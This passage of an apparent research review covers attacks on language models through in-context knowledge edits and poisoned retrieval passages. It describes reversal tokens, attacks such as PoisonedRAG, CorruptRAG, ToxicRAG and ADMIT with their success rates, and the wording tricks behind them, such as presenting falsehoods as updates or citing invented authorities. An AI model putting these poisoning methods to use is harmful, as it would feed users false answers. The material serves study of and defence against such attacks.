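Fastowski and colleagues trained detectors on three related measures of uncertainty. They scored them by area under the ROC curve, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked answer as more suspicious than a random unattacked one. The average was 94.8% for attacks that told the model to answer wrongly and 86.7% for attacks that used false statements. A single detector for all the attacks did worse than detectors specialised for particular attacks.

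One reason is that some attacks lower a model's certainty while others can raise it. The instruction made every model less certain, but a false statement made Phi-3.5-mini slightly more certain, and Phi was the model that false statements misled most often. A warning based on high uncertainty could therefore miss the cases where the attack worked best. Mao and colleagues found a similar limit with a classifier they trained on GPT-2 XL. It could detect IKE edits from output probabilities alone, but they found that such detectors need training for each editing method and don't work well on new ones.

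### Restoring the stored answer

An in-context edit leaves traces of the stored fact in the output. On GPT-J, more than 60% of the original top answers were still among the ten most likely next tokens after the edit. Youssef and colleagues therefore trained *reversal tokens*, special tokens placed between the edit and the question to make the model ignore everything before them. (The same group's persuasion tokens, described earlier, do the reverse and strengthen an edit.)

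As with persuasion tokens, training changes only the new tokens' embeddings. With e for the editing text, t for the reversal tokens and x for the question, it minimises

L = KL( P(e ⊕ t ⊕ x) ‖ P(x) ) + KL( P(t ⊕ x) ‖ P(x) ),

where P(…) is the model's distribution over the next token after that input. The first term pushes the model towards its original answer despite the edit. The second is meant to stop the tokens from changing anything when there is no edit to reverse.

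These learned tokens don't correspond to any text a person could type, so the researchers also searched for ordinary tokens from the model's vocabulary with the same effect. The score is how often the model's next token matches the one it would produce from the question alone. The averages below cover one to ten tokens, with five training runs for each number of tokens.

| Model | Edited prompts restored, learned tokens (%) | Edited prompts restored, ordinary tokens (%) | Unedited prompts unchanged, learned tokens (%) | Unedited prompts unchanged, ordinary tokens (%) |
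|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 66.7 | 38.3 | 84.3 | 74.6 |
| GPT-J | 80.8 | 42.9 | 86.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.7 | 0.6 | 91.5 | 75.7 |

Without reversal tokens, the edited and original outputs matched in at most 2.2% of cases. One learned reversal token restored 82.4% of Llama's answers, and ten restored 84.4%. Results on GPT-2 XL varied widely between training runs.

On the two GPT models, the search for ordinary tokens succeeded mainly when it found the marker for the start of a new text. That marker alone restored 75.7% of GPT-2 XL's answers, while the four other single tokens it found restored about 4% each. With an IKE edit in the prompt, the question received 15% of the attention it would have had alone, and adding the marker raised this to 38%. The same marker didn't work on Llama 3.1, possibly because its developers trained that model differently.

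Learned tokens also changed the model's answer to between 8% and 16% of unedited prompts, while ordinary tokens changed 24% to 30%. Youssef and colleagues suggest running the detector first and adding reversal tokens only to the prompts it flags. If the errors of the two steps were independent, this would restore about 72% of edited answers on Llama and alter just under 2% of unedited ones.

The tokens were less reliable on Llama when the edits came without demonstrations. In a test with edits from MQuAKE, they restored nearly all of GPT-J's original answers but only 63.5% of Llama's. Mao and colleagues also tried to reverse in-context edits through the prompt, and described the recovery as partial, unstable and sensitive to the wording. They add that weight edits are even harder to undo without a copy of the original model.

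Besides their reliance on CounterFact, Youssef and colleagues acknowledge that users may lack the model access that learned tokens require. Their later position paper repeats this point and calls for reversal methods that don't need such access. Deciding where to put the tokens is also difficult in practice. In the experiments, the researchers knew where the edit ended and the question began, but a company that receives both as one string from a compromised browser extension would have to guess.

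### Reversal also removes honest updates

In the earlier example, a model still has Rishi Sunak as British prime minister. If an operator's edit correctly names Keir Starmer, reversal tokens placed after it would push the model back towards Sunak, because the training target P(x) is always the answer the model would give with no other text in the prompt, even when the edit is true. Returning to the stored answer always counted as a success on CounterFact because the edits there are false, but it would be a failure when the edit is correct.

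Running the detector first doesn't help, because an operator's IKE edit has the same format as an attacker's and should affect the probabilities in much the same way. Chen and colleagues concluded that malicious edits are hard to distinguish from honest ones, although their evidence was again scores on general tests. The position paper cites a 2024 attempt to separate benign edits from misinformation, bias and offensive content (*Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*). A classifier may well recognise an insult or a stereotype, but a sentence that names the wrong prime minister can have the same form as one that names the right one, and a model with outdated memory can't reliably tell which is true.

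EditRisk-Bench accidentally illustrates the problem, because one of its misinformation sets, MQuAKE-T, consists of real changes in the world that other researchers use to test honest updates. Mao and colleagues found that IKE gave higher multi-hop scores on these edits than on invented ones, and concluded that models accept plausible changes more readily. Their other figures don't really support this. On four of the five open models, IKE got the model to adopt individual facts less often when the edits were real changes. On Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 58.3% to 39.0%. The multi-hop scores may have been higher because about three-quarters of the MQuAKE-T questions need only two steps, compared with 38% of the questions about invented edits.

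Honest and malicious edits differ in who wrote them, so a defence could tell them apart if the operator recorded who wrote each one. Reversal tokens affect only the text before them, so an operator could in principle put untrusted text first, then the tokens, then its own corrections and the question. Youssef and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. Signing the user's query would protect against some intermediaries more directly, because the server could detect any text added on the way. Signing wouldn't help if the attacker controls the service that writes and signs the prompt.

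## Poisoned passages against memory and against true passages

An attacker who can't write into the prompt may still be able to add a passage to the document collection that a system searches. This gives the attacker less control, because a poisoned passage has to meet two conditions. The search step must retrieve it for the user's question, and the model must then give the attacker's answer. If R is the event that the system retrieves the passage and A the event that the model gives the attacker's answer, then

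attack success rate = P(R) × P(A | R),

assuming that the model wouldn't have given the false answer anyway.

### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

A retriever can select a poisoned passage that fails to make the model give the attacker's answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared several attacks that each planted one passage per question in a system that gave the model the five best-matching passages. One attack only optimised random text to match the question. On Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, the retriever selected this text every time, but GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to only 2% of the questions. When the planted passage fluently stated the false answer, the retriever selected it 99% of the time and GPT-4o gave the false answer 52% of the time.

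Those fluent passages came from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attack that most later work builds on. Zou and colleagues tested it on three question sets: NQ, HotpotQA (whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) and MS-MARCO (Bing searches). The three collections hold about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages. They planted five passages for each targeted question and reported attack success of about 90%. The simpler version of the attack required no access to the retriever or the answering model.

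A made-up passage can outrank millions of real ones because the attacker writes it for one question, while real passages are about many things. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how many episodes the fourth season of the TV series *Chicago Fire* has. The closest genuine passage in the collection, a note about audience ratings, had a similarity score of 1.216, while the best poisoned passage scored 1.406. Four of the five planted passages reached the top ten.

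The number of planted passages matters a great deal. If a system retrieves five passages and the attacker has planted five, the prompt may contain only poisoned passages. Real collections also offer limited opposition, since for most of the 50 NQ questions that Zhang and colleagues checked, fewer than three of the top five genuine passages were relevant. With one PoisonedRAG passage per question instead of five, attack success on four GPT models ranged from 52% to 83%.

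### Falsehoods written as updates

An attacker limited to one passage can compensate through its wording. In CorruptRAG, Zhang and colleagues' own attack, the passage describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. The attack succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across the same models and datasets. Removing "latest" or "outdated" lowered success by at most six percentage points, so the attack did not depend on either word alone. Like an in-context edit, such a passage names the old answer and replaces it.

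*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea with passages that acknowledge the accepted answer, describe invented events that supposedly made it obsolete, and claim that several authorities now agree on the new one. The paper compared this attack with four others on four small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, again with one passage per question. The table shows attack success averaged over the models. The last column is the share of MS-MARCO questions for which the retriever returned at least one planted passage.

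| Attack | NQ (%) | HotpotQA (%) | MS-MARCO (%) | Poison retrieved, MS-MARCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, a plain false claim | 36 | 31 | 38 | 88 |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 54 | 43 | 37 | 83 |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a language model | 76 | 59 | 60 | 83 |
| AuthChain, invented evidence and an authority | 81 | 68 | 56 | 77 |
| ToxicRAG | 88 | 78 | 62 | 66 |

On MS-MARCO, the retriever returned plain false claims for 88% of questions, but they changed the answer for only 38%. ToxicRAG's passages were retrieved for 66% and changed the answer for 62%, so the models gave the false answer almost every time a poisoned passage was retrieved. This calculation is rough, because the retrieval figure also counts passages planted for other questions. Still, it fits Li and colleagues' finding that a short story explaining a change made a model much less likely to deny it, which suggests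 that explanations help false passages as much as they help edits.

The high scores on NQ and HotpotQA are less convincing. Lu and colleagues searched only part of each collection. On NQ they indexed 100 planted passages with only 115 to 127 genuine ones, and nearly half of the passages the retriever returned were poisoned. Scores also varied between runs. With the same model and retriever, ToxicRAG scored 88% on NQ in the main comparison and 71% in a later test. The attacks may also have been tested on different questions, so ToxicRAG's lead of a few points over AuthChain means little. The gap between plain claims and explained ones is much larger and probably real.

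### One passage against the model's memory

Su and colleagues set retrieval aside for most of their experiments and put chosen passages straight into the prompt. They used three kinds:

- A poisoned passage, written by a language model to support a false answer.
- An ordinary passage, the closest genuine match in the collection. (Su and colleagues call these "untouched".)
- A *guiding passage*, written in the same way as the poison but to support the true answer.

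The model chose between the true answer, the false answer and "I don't know". Su and colleagues scored the results with a version of F1 that takes refusals into account. If c is the number of correct answers, w the number of wrong ones and a the number of times the model chose "I don't know", their definition simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (2c + 2w + a).

A refusal therefore costs half as much as a wrong answer. A model that always guessed between the two answers would score about 50%. These are the results on NQ with one passage in the prompt:

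| Model | No passage (%) | Ordinary passage (%) | Poisoned passage (%) | Guiding passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.5 | 87.4 | 49.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4 | 94.4 | 72.5 | 35.5 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.4 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.8 | 77.3 | 37.4 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.3 | 83.9 | 51.0 | 98.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.4 | 71.0 | 59.4 | 93.8 |

A single poisoned passage sharply lowered the models' scores, even though they knew most of the answers. GPT-4's score fell from 94.4% to 35.5%. Judging from its precision and recall, it chose the false answer 53% of the time, the true one 33% of the time and "I don't know" the rest of the time.

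Ordinary passages also lowered the scores, but mostly because models declined to answer. With an ordinary passage, Claude chose no wrong answers but refused to answer 45% of the questions. The prompt told models to choose "I don't know" if they couldn't find the answer, and a single genuine passage often doesn't contain it, so Claude's refusals were probably due to this instruction rather than a loss of knowledge.

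*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports a more extreme case of this with Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 83.7% of questions correctly without any passages, and 77.6% with three retrieved passages and an instruction to answer only from them. Given three true but irrelevant passages and the same instruction, it refused to answer every time. A model's memory can't protect it from poisoned passages if the prompt forbids the model to use that memory.

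Fasolino then falsified some of the three passages by swapping a name or number or inserting a negation. One edit placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. Because Fasolino changed the text after retrieval, the experiment tests only how the edits affect the answer.

| Passages falsified | Correct answers lost (%) | Answers containing the false detail (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
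| 1 of 3 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| 2 of 3 | 54.0 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| 3 of 3 | 72.0 | 15.2 | 62.9 |

The first column covers only questions that the model answered correctly from the unaltered passages. Most of the damage came from refusals and other errors, since the false detail appeared in fewer than a quarter of answers even in the worst case. More than half of the answers that repeated it also said that there wasn't enough information. The model repeated a swapped name or number in 15.2% of answers, but an inserted negation in only 1.1%. That might be because a swapped name gives the model an alternative answer, while a negation only removes the old one. The experiment used 37 different questions, so the percentages are imprecise, and the 35.7% could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 48%.

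### Telling the model to doubt or trust its passages

The models that Su and colleagues tested could have rejected many of the false answers from memory, so the researchers tried a sceptical prompt that let the model mark the passage as wrong and choose its own answer. The table shows the results on NQ with one poisoned passage, as shares calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | False answers, neutral prompt (%) | False answers, sceptical prompt (%) | Refusals, neutral prompt (%) | Refusals, sceptical prompt (%) |
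|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48 | 63 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 53 | 21 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52 | 56 | 13 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 43 | 35 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 12 | 35 | 1 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave far fewer false answers. Claude gave slightly fewer, but its main change was to stop refusing and usually choose correctly, which raised its F1 from 59.4% to 87.4%.

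With the sceptical prompt, the two weakest models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, gave more false answers on all three datasets, by between 1 and 16 points. The F1 scores do not fully reflect this. Llama 3 8B's F1 on NQ rose from 37.4% to 44.0%, but it also gave the attacker's answer more often, because some of its refusals turned into false answers.

Su and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' knowledge and reasoning. Knowledge can't be the whole reason, since GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored almost the same on NQ without passages and only Llama benefited. The sceptical prompt also gave the models five options instead of three, which may have confused the weaker ones.

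When the passage was poisoned, the opposite instruction, to trust the passage over the model's own judgement, cut GPT-4's F1 to 5.0% on NQ and 1.0% on MS-MARCO. GPT-3.5 still scored 32.8% and 20.2%. As in Fastowski and colleagues' tests, an instruction harmed a strong model more than a false claim alone did. An operator who tells a model to accept whatever its context states, so that edits work reliably, also makes the model reliably accept poisoned passages.

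When the passage was true, the sceptical prompt lowered F1 by three points at most and sometimes raised it. However, the models could mostly answer these questions from memory, so doubting a passage rarely led them away from the truth. Su and colleagues didn't test cases where a model's memory is out of date and the passage contains a genuine update. In those cases, the same instruction could encourage the model to go back to the old answer.

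The sceptical prompt also helped when the system retrieved its own passages. Su and colleagues planted five poisoned passages per NQ question and gave the models the top ten results. GPT-4 scored 44.9% with a neutral prompt and the Contriever retriever, and 78.0% with a sceptical prompt and the DPR-Single retriever. Even with the best combination of prompt and retriever, every model scored lower on NQ than it did without retrieval.

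The paper recommends DPR retrievers as more robust, but this advice holds only on NQ. On HotpotQA, with a neutral prompt, the four stronger models all scored lower with DPR-Single than with any of the other four retrievers.

### Adding true passages to the prompt

Retrieving more text may do little to offset a poisoned passage. When Su and colleagues kept one poisoned passage in the prompt and added more and more ordinary ones, the scores hardly changed. The scores fell steadily when they instead kept the total at ten passages and raised the number of poisoned ones from one to five. They suspect that the number of poisoned passages matters more than their share of the prompt.

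A simpler possibility is that genuine passages rarely contradict the poisoned ones. In the *Chicago Fire* example, the genuine passages discuss ratings, renewals and other seasons, so even with ten of them, the false episode count would still be the only direct answer.

Guiding passages do contradict the poisoned ones, and they worked much better. Su and colleagues combined zero, two or four guiding passages with up to five poisoned passages. At each level of poisoning, more guiding passages gave higher scores, and the gain was largest at the highest level. The paper charts these results without giving exact values. Models gained almost as much from guiding passages under the sceptical prompt as under the neutral one.

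Zhang and colleagues tested much the same remedy under the name *correct knowledge expansion*. For each targeted question, GPT-4o-mini wrote five passages supporting the right answer, and the researchers added them to the collection alongside one poisoned passage. These are the attack success rates before and after:

| Attack | NQ (%) | HotpotQA (%) | MS-MARCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 69 → 14 | 83 → 1 | 69 → 17 |
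| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 97 → 80 | 98 → 74 | 92 → 72 |
| CorruptRAG, reworded | 95 → 81 | 97 → 74 | 96 → 77 |

Five true passages made the plain false claim almost completely ineffective on HotpotQA and much less effective on the other datasets. Part of the drop may come from retrieving more passages, because the defended system retrieved ten, while the undefended figures match runs with five. The larger number is unlikely to matter much for CorruptRAG, whose success hardly changed between 5 and 30 retrieved passages.

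CorruptRAG still succeeded about three-quarters of the time against five passages that contradicted it. I think the most likely reason is its wording.

 

If a poisoned passage warns that many sources still give an outdated answer, every true passage in the prompt looks like one of those sources, so adding more true passages does little to discredit the warning. An honest correction worded this way might have the same advantage over outdated documents.

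Using correct knowledge expansion as a defence requires the operator to know which questions an attacker will target and what the right answers are. An operator who knew this could instead put the answers directly into the prompt as edits.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) varied the mixture but kept the total at three passages. It used 100 questions about common misconceptions and other facts, and counted only those a model had first answered correctly from memory. The table shows how often the model then got those questions wrong.

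| Passages in the prompt | GPT-4o (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 true | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| 2 true, 1 false | 41.9 | 47.9 |
| 1 true, 2 false | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| 3 false | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The first row is surprising because GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers even when the prompt contained no poisoned passages, and only three more when a false passage replaced one of the true ones. The "true" passages came from an automatic keyword search of Wikipedia, and nobody checked that each one contained the answer, so many of them were probably closer to Su and colleagues' ordinary passages than to their guiding ones.

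The wording of the errors supports this. Yigit-Sert rated how confident each wrong answer sounded, from 0 to 2, and GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three true ones. The errors with true passages must have averaged at most 0.4, so most were hedged. False passages seem to have made GPT-4o confident in its wrong answers, whereas unhelpful ones left it unsure.

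### Poison against real evidence

Guiding passages are artificial because a language model writes them to answer the exact question. Fact-checking systems offer a more natural test because they search collections that contain real evidence for or against a claim. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacked such systems on four datasets covering general knowledge, science, health and climate. The method revises a passage until it misleads a stand-in fact-checker that also has true evidence. An attack counted as successful only if it reversed the verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or vice versa, so a verdict of "not enough information" didn't count.

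The paper reports an average success rate of 86%, and its abstract says the attack stays robust against strong counter-evidence. When the system retrieved only five passages, the five planted passages could fill the whole prompt, and the attack succeeded 90% of the time on open models, 86% on reasoning models and 84% on commercial ones. In the tests with the most counter-evidence, which the 86% doesn't cover, the system retrieved ten passages, five of them true, and the rates were 80%, 67% and 65%.

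The next table averages the results over the four datasets, with ten passages retrieved each time.

| Model | Planted passages | PoisonedRAG (%) | CorruptRAG (%) | ADMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 47 | 45 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 59 | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 27 | 35 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 57 | 43 | 68 |
| o1-mini | 1 | 41 | 48 | 48 |
| o1-mini | 5 | 50 | 46 | 63 |

One planted passage reversed GPT-4o's verdict on 38% of claims, even though up to nine of the ten passages were genuine. That is far below 86%, but still high for a single document. Wu and colleagues also write that reasoning models are more vulnerable than other kinds, but their own averages don't support this, because attacks succeeded more often against open models in both settings.

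CorruptRAG did much worse here than in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where it succeeded on at least 84% of questions with GPT-4o. This may be because real evidence about the exact claim is harder to dismiss as outdated than loosely related passages are. However, the two papers also differ in task, number of passages and attack setup, so we can't tell from this comparison whether that explains the gap.

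The ADMIT passages often explain away the true evidence instead of just contradicting it. One was a fake news report claiming that another actor had performed Leonardo DiCaprio's scenes in *The Wolf of Wall Street* and that DiCaprio's likeness was added digitally. Genuine passages that credit DiCaprio are consistent with that story, much as true passages are consistent with CorruptRAG's warning about outdated sources.

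Searching repeatedly didn't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues tested agents that could rephrase the question and search again before deciding. Attacks succeeded 37% to 65% of the time at the lowest level of poisoning and 88% to 94% of the time at the highest.

### How a guiding passage differs from an in-context edit

A guiding passage works much like a bare edit, since both are short texts that state the wanted answer to a particular question. Su and colleagues' experiments therefore come closest of these studies to testing a correction against a poisoned passage. Three differences limit what we can learn from them about edits.

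The most important difference is how the text reaches the model. An operator places an edit directly in the prompt, so it is always there, and the operator can choose its position and label. A guiding passage in a live system has to be retrieved first. Su and colleagues added five guiding passages per question to the NQ collection, and depending on the retriever, at least one reached the top ten for 93% to 100% of questions. For poisoned passages, the range was 83% to 99%. The true passages thus had a slight advantage in retrieval, but a correction stored this way would still be missing for some questions. When retrieved, it would appear in the same block of text as the poisoned passages, with nothing to show that the operator wrote it.

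Rewording the question can also keep a stored correction out of the prompt. As a defence against poisoned passages, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rephrase each question before the search. On MS-MARCO, the rate at which the retriever found the fixed-wording CorruptRAG passage fell from 95% to 82%, and attack success fell from 92% to 74%. Rewording would presumably make a guiding passage harder to retrieve too. An edit already in the prompt can fail on a reworded question only if the model doesn't apply it.

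Guiding passages also lack demonstrations like IKE's, which mainly keep an edit from changing neighbouring facts. Su and colleagues scored only the targeted questions, so their results don't show whether guiding or poisoned passages changed answers about neighbouring facts.

The last difference is the role of memory. Most of the models could answer more than 90% of the NQ questions without any passage, so a guiding passage usually agreed with the stored fact, and the poison had to overcome both. An edit normally contradicts the stored fact. If an operator corrects an outdated answer and a planted passage repeats the old one, the model's memory agrees with the poison. Results from guiding passages therefore probably overstate how well a correction would resist poison when the stored fact is out of date.

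## A correction and a contradicting document in the same prompt

The direct way to test whether a model follows an in-context edit over a poisoned passage is to put both in one prompt and see which answer it gives. A brief search found no experiment that does this with either IKE or a bare edit, although a longer search might find one.

The gap may be partly due to how researchers divide the subject. Wang and colleagues treat editing and RAG as separate tasks, which makes poisoned documents a problem for RAG. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026), a paper on weight edits, counts IKE as a form of RAG and therefore leaves it out. *PromptCD* (2026) describes in-context editing as common in RAG systems, and tests IKE and MeLLo on 1,000 cases at once to simulate realistic retrieval. That tests whether a model can use the right edit when the system has to find it among many, but not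 whether the model still uses the edit when a planted text contradicts it.

The closest experiments each leave out part of the conflict between a correction and a contradicting document in the same prompt. In one, a photograph rather than a passage contradicts the edit. In others, the contradicting document is out of date rather than deliberately false, or the edit is in the model's weights and the prompt contains only the distracting text.

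### A photograph against an IKE edit

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, gave models that read both text and images a photograph, an IKE edit and a question about the photograph. In one case the picture showed the Central Library of UNAM, the Mexican university, and the edit changed the institution to Brasenose College, Oxford. They classed 1,070 cases as conflicts, either because the original name was visible in the picture or because the picture showed the wrong kind of thing, such as a cartoon when the edit named a real person. They classed the other 1,623 as "normal".

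An edit counted as successful only if the model gave the new answer and its reasoning relied on the edit, according to a judge model. Each cell below gives the success rate in normal cases, then in conflict cases.

| Question | LLaVA-1.5 (%) | Qwen2.5-VL (%) | Vision-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 96.8 → 89.4 | 21.3 → 5.2 | 52.6 → 9.3 |
| Same question, new photograph of the subject | 99.7 → 92.3 | 23.7 → 6.1 | 57.2 → 10.8 |
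| Who or what is shown, after a two-sentence edit | 97.6 → 78.4 | 54.6 → 16.4 | 72.8 → 21.6 |
| A detail stated in the two-sentence edit | 100 → 98.7 | 89.3 → 76.8 | 84.3 → 74.7 |

Vision-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In conflict cases, it typically described the picture from what it already knew, noted that the edit contradicted this, and rejected the edit. However, the fall from 57.2% to 10.8% compares different photographs, and a picture with a name printed on it is easier to recognise regardless of the edit.

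Huang and colleagues conclude that the drop is specific to models that can reason against an edit, because LLaVA-1.5 writes no reasoning and mostly kept following the text. Their results for Qwen2.5-VL don't fit this, because they describe it as having no built-in chain-of-thought reasoning, yet it followed the edits least often of the three models, even in normal cases. LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the three, may instead have kept following the text because it recognises fewer of the subjects or is more easily influenced by text.

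The last row is the most relevant to poisoned passages. When the question asked about a detail in the edit, such as a date or location, all three models used the edit in about three-quarters or more of conflict cases. A photograph rarely shows such details, so it offered no competing answer, but a passage an attacker writes for a particular question always does.

In these cases the photograph was genuine and the edit was false, so a model that rejected the edit was right. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same model would keep a true correction when a fake document contradicted it.

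Huang and colleagues treated the rejections as a fault and trained Qwen2.5-VL to follow the edits instead. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 worked examples, a third of them conflicts in which the reasoning acknowledges the picture and then follows the edit. They then used reinforcement learning with extra reward for that pattern. Success in conflict cases rose to 96.9%, the same as with fine-tuning alone. A model trained this way would follow an attacker's false edit as readily as an operator's true correction. The trained model also used irrelevant edits. When the photograph showed a subject that no edit concerned, its reasoning and answer stayed free of them in only 68.1% of cases, partly because the search step sometimes supplied one anyway.

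### An outdated document beside its correction

In Shepard (2026), *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, the correction and the document it contradicts are both text. The paper studies saving a model's processed reading of a document so that the model doesn't have to reread it for every question. To find out whether corrections can be supplied alongside an old document, Shepard also tested the ordinary arrangement, in which the model reads both together.

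Each prompt contained a document with about 6,000 tokens of invented records, one of them out of date, and between 1 and 512 one-sentence updates. Only one of the updates corrected the outdated record. Most of the tests used two-hop questions. Shepard kept only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from a corrected document and wrongly from the outdated one, so a correction that has no effect scores 0% and one that works as well as rewriting the document scores 100%.

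With a single correction in the prompt, the model answered correctly 34.1% of the time. With 512 updates, accuracy fell to 9.0%, and the model gave the outdated answer 64% of the time and some other wrong answer 26% of the time. Accuracy fell much less when sentences of the same length that revised nothing replaced the irrelevant updates, so the other revisions must have interfered beyond simply adding text. Retrieving just the best-matching updates raised accuracy only to 23.5%, even though the retriever always ranked the right one first.

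The models did much better on questions that needed only one fact, scoring about 63% with one update and about 80% with 32. These scores are still well below the near-perfect edit success that Youssef and colleagues found for direct questions with 100 other edits in the prompt. Their prompts had no document repeating the old answer, which may account for much of the gap, although the models, questions and scoring also differed.

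The wording of the correction made the largest difference. Shepard tried several versions of a single correction on the two-hop questions:

| Text added to the outdated document | Model gives the answer in that text (%) |
|---|---|
| Prose that names the question and gives the new answer | 92.9 |
| Template that quotes the question and calls the answer verified | 92.4 |
| The revised fact alone | 44.4 |
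| A realistic revision sentence | about 34 |
| The new value with a label, but no mention of the question | 10.6 |
| The same template with a false answer | 87.7 |

The third row is essentially a bare edit, and the model usually followed the outdated document instead. Naming the question in the edit more than doubled its success rate, but the last row suggests the model wasn't checking whether the update was relevant or true, since it accepted a false value almost as often as the correct one. Shepard compares this to prompt injection and concludes that whoever words the update determines the model's answer.

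The attacker would often have the advantage. An operator who records that a prime minister has changed can't foresee every question that depends on the change, especially two-hop ones. An attacker who plants a passage for a chosen question already knows that question, and repeating it in the passage should also help the search step find the passage. Shepard suggests having a model generate the likely questions when an update arrives, but warns that a wrongly generated question would do active harm.

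No experiment in the paper tested a true correction against a false passage when both named the question. The facts were invented, so the experiments also didn't test how the model's own memory of a fact affects its answer. Nearly all the results come from one model, though naming the question had the same effect in a small check on Qwen3-8B, where scores were higher overall.

When the passages concern real facts, what a model learned in training can also affect its answer. *ViAdminShift* put passages from before and after Vietnam's 2025 reform into the same prompt and recorded separately how often models gave the outdated answer. Small models whose training hadn't covered the reform gave it for 14% to 30% of questions, compared with 0% to 5% for five models with knowledge of the reform. The small models' memory agreed with the old passage, while the other five models' memory could support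 the new one. That would explain the difference, but the five also differed from the small models in size or provider. For 79% of the questions in the full benchmark, the newer passage came from a template that included a date, which may have made it easier to recognise as current.

HoH, a 2025 benchmark by Ouyang and colleagues, also examines outdated documents in retrieval. In both benchmarks, the old text is not meant to deceive, so a model can use the dates to determine which passage to prefer. An attacker, however, can put a recent date on a false passage.

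### Weight edits and distracting text

Researchers have studied the effect of distracting text more thoroughly for weight edits than for corrections in the prompt. In an experiment described earlier, Gu and colleagues found that a passage supporting the old answer undid most AlphaEdit edits. Text that doesn't contradict the edit can have a similar effect.

In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) built the CHED dataset by writing short sentences to go before CounterFact prompts. For an edit that makes Michael Jordan a soccer player, one sentence says that he started playing basketball in high school, and another mentions only FIBA, the international basketball federation. They counted an edit as successful if the next 50 tokens contained the new answer but not the old one. The table shows the results on Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits with MEMIT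 or CoRE, their own weight-editing method.

| Sentence before the prompt | Unedited (%) | MEMIT (%) | CoRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Names the subject | 1.1 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| Names the old answer | 0.4 | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| Names something related to the old answer | 0.9 | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| Names the new answer | 40.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 |

A sentence containing the old answer roughly halved MEMIT's success. Some of that drop probably comes from the scoring, because a model that has just read about basketball may give the new answer and then mention basketball again. In another test, MEMIT's success after a word related to the old answer rose from 72.7% to 86.5% when Park and colleagues checked only the first 10 tokens. The figure fell to 73.9% when the same sentences appeared as a user's message in a chat.

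The first column is more worrying for retrieval. A sentence that named the new answer led the unedited model to give that answer 40.1% of the time, even though the sentence was often about something else, such as athletes who leave soccer for other sports. A retrieved passage may therefore lead a model to an answer merely by mentioning that answer.

CoRE changes how MEMIT calculates the new value for a fact. It puts sentences with the subject, old answer and new answer before the edited prompt, and adds a penalty for differences between the model's internal states:

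L = L_MEMIT + (λ / LD) Σ_ℓ Σ_{i<j} ‖hᵢ^ℓ − hⱼ^ℓ‖²

Here L_MEMIT is the original objective, hᵢ^ℓ is the state in layer ℓ after the i-th sentence, and the L and D in the fraction are the numbers of layers and dimensions. A small penalty means the edit produces nearly the same state whatever text comes before it. An in-context edit has no stored value to adjust this way. The nearest equivalent might be demonstrations that include a distracting passage and still end with the new fact's answer.

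Park and colleagues also tried IKE, but left it out of their main comparison because it succeeded in at most 1% of cases. This result conflicts so sharply with others that it probably reflects the set-up. One possible cause is that the model continues IKE's pattern of examples after answering. Since retain demonstrations often end in the old answer, a 50-token output would leave room for that answer to appear.

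Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, used stronger distractions and called the result superficial editing. They preceded each prompt with a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, several repetitions of its name, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Without these additions, AlphaEdit had 100% edit success on Llama 3 8B. The model gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases with the summary, 68.2% with the repeated name and 34.5% with the question. The question had the smallest effect even though it was the only addition that linked the old answer to the subject, but each addition was tested on its own set of cases.

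Xie and colleagues built the dataset from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already gone back to its old answer, so these aren't general failure rates. They still show that repeating a name can undo an edit that seemed perfect.

To find where the reversal happens, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without the added text and copied internal states from one run to the other. Copying a late layer's state at the end of the prompt was enough to make the old answer more probable than the new one. They traced the effect to particular attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between tokens) that brought the old answer back in the later layers.

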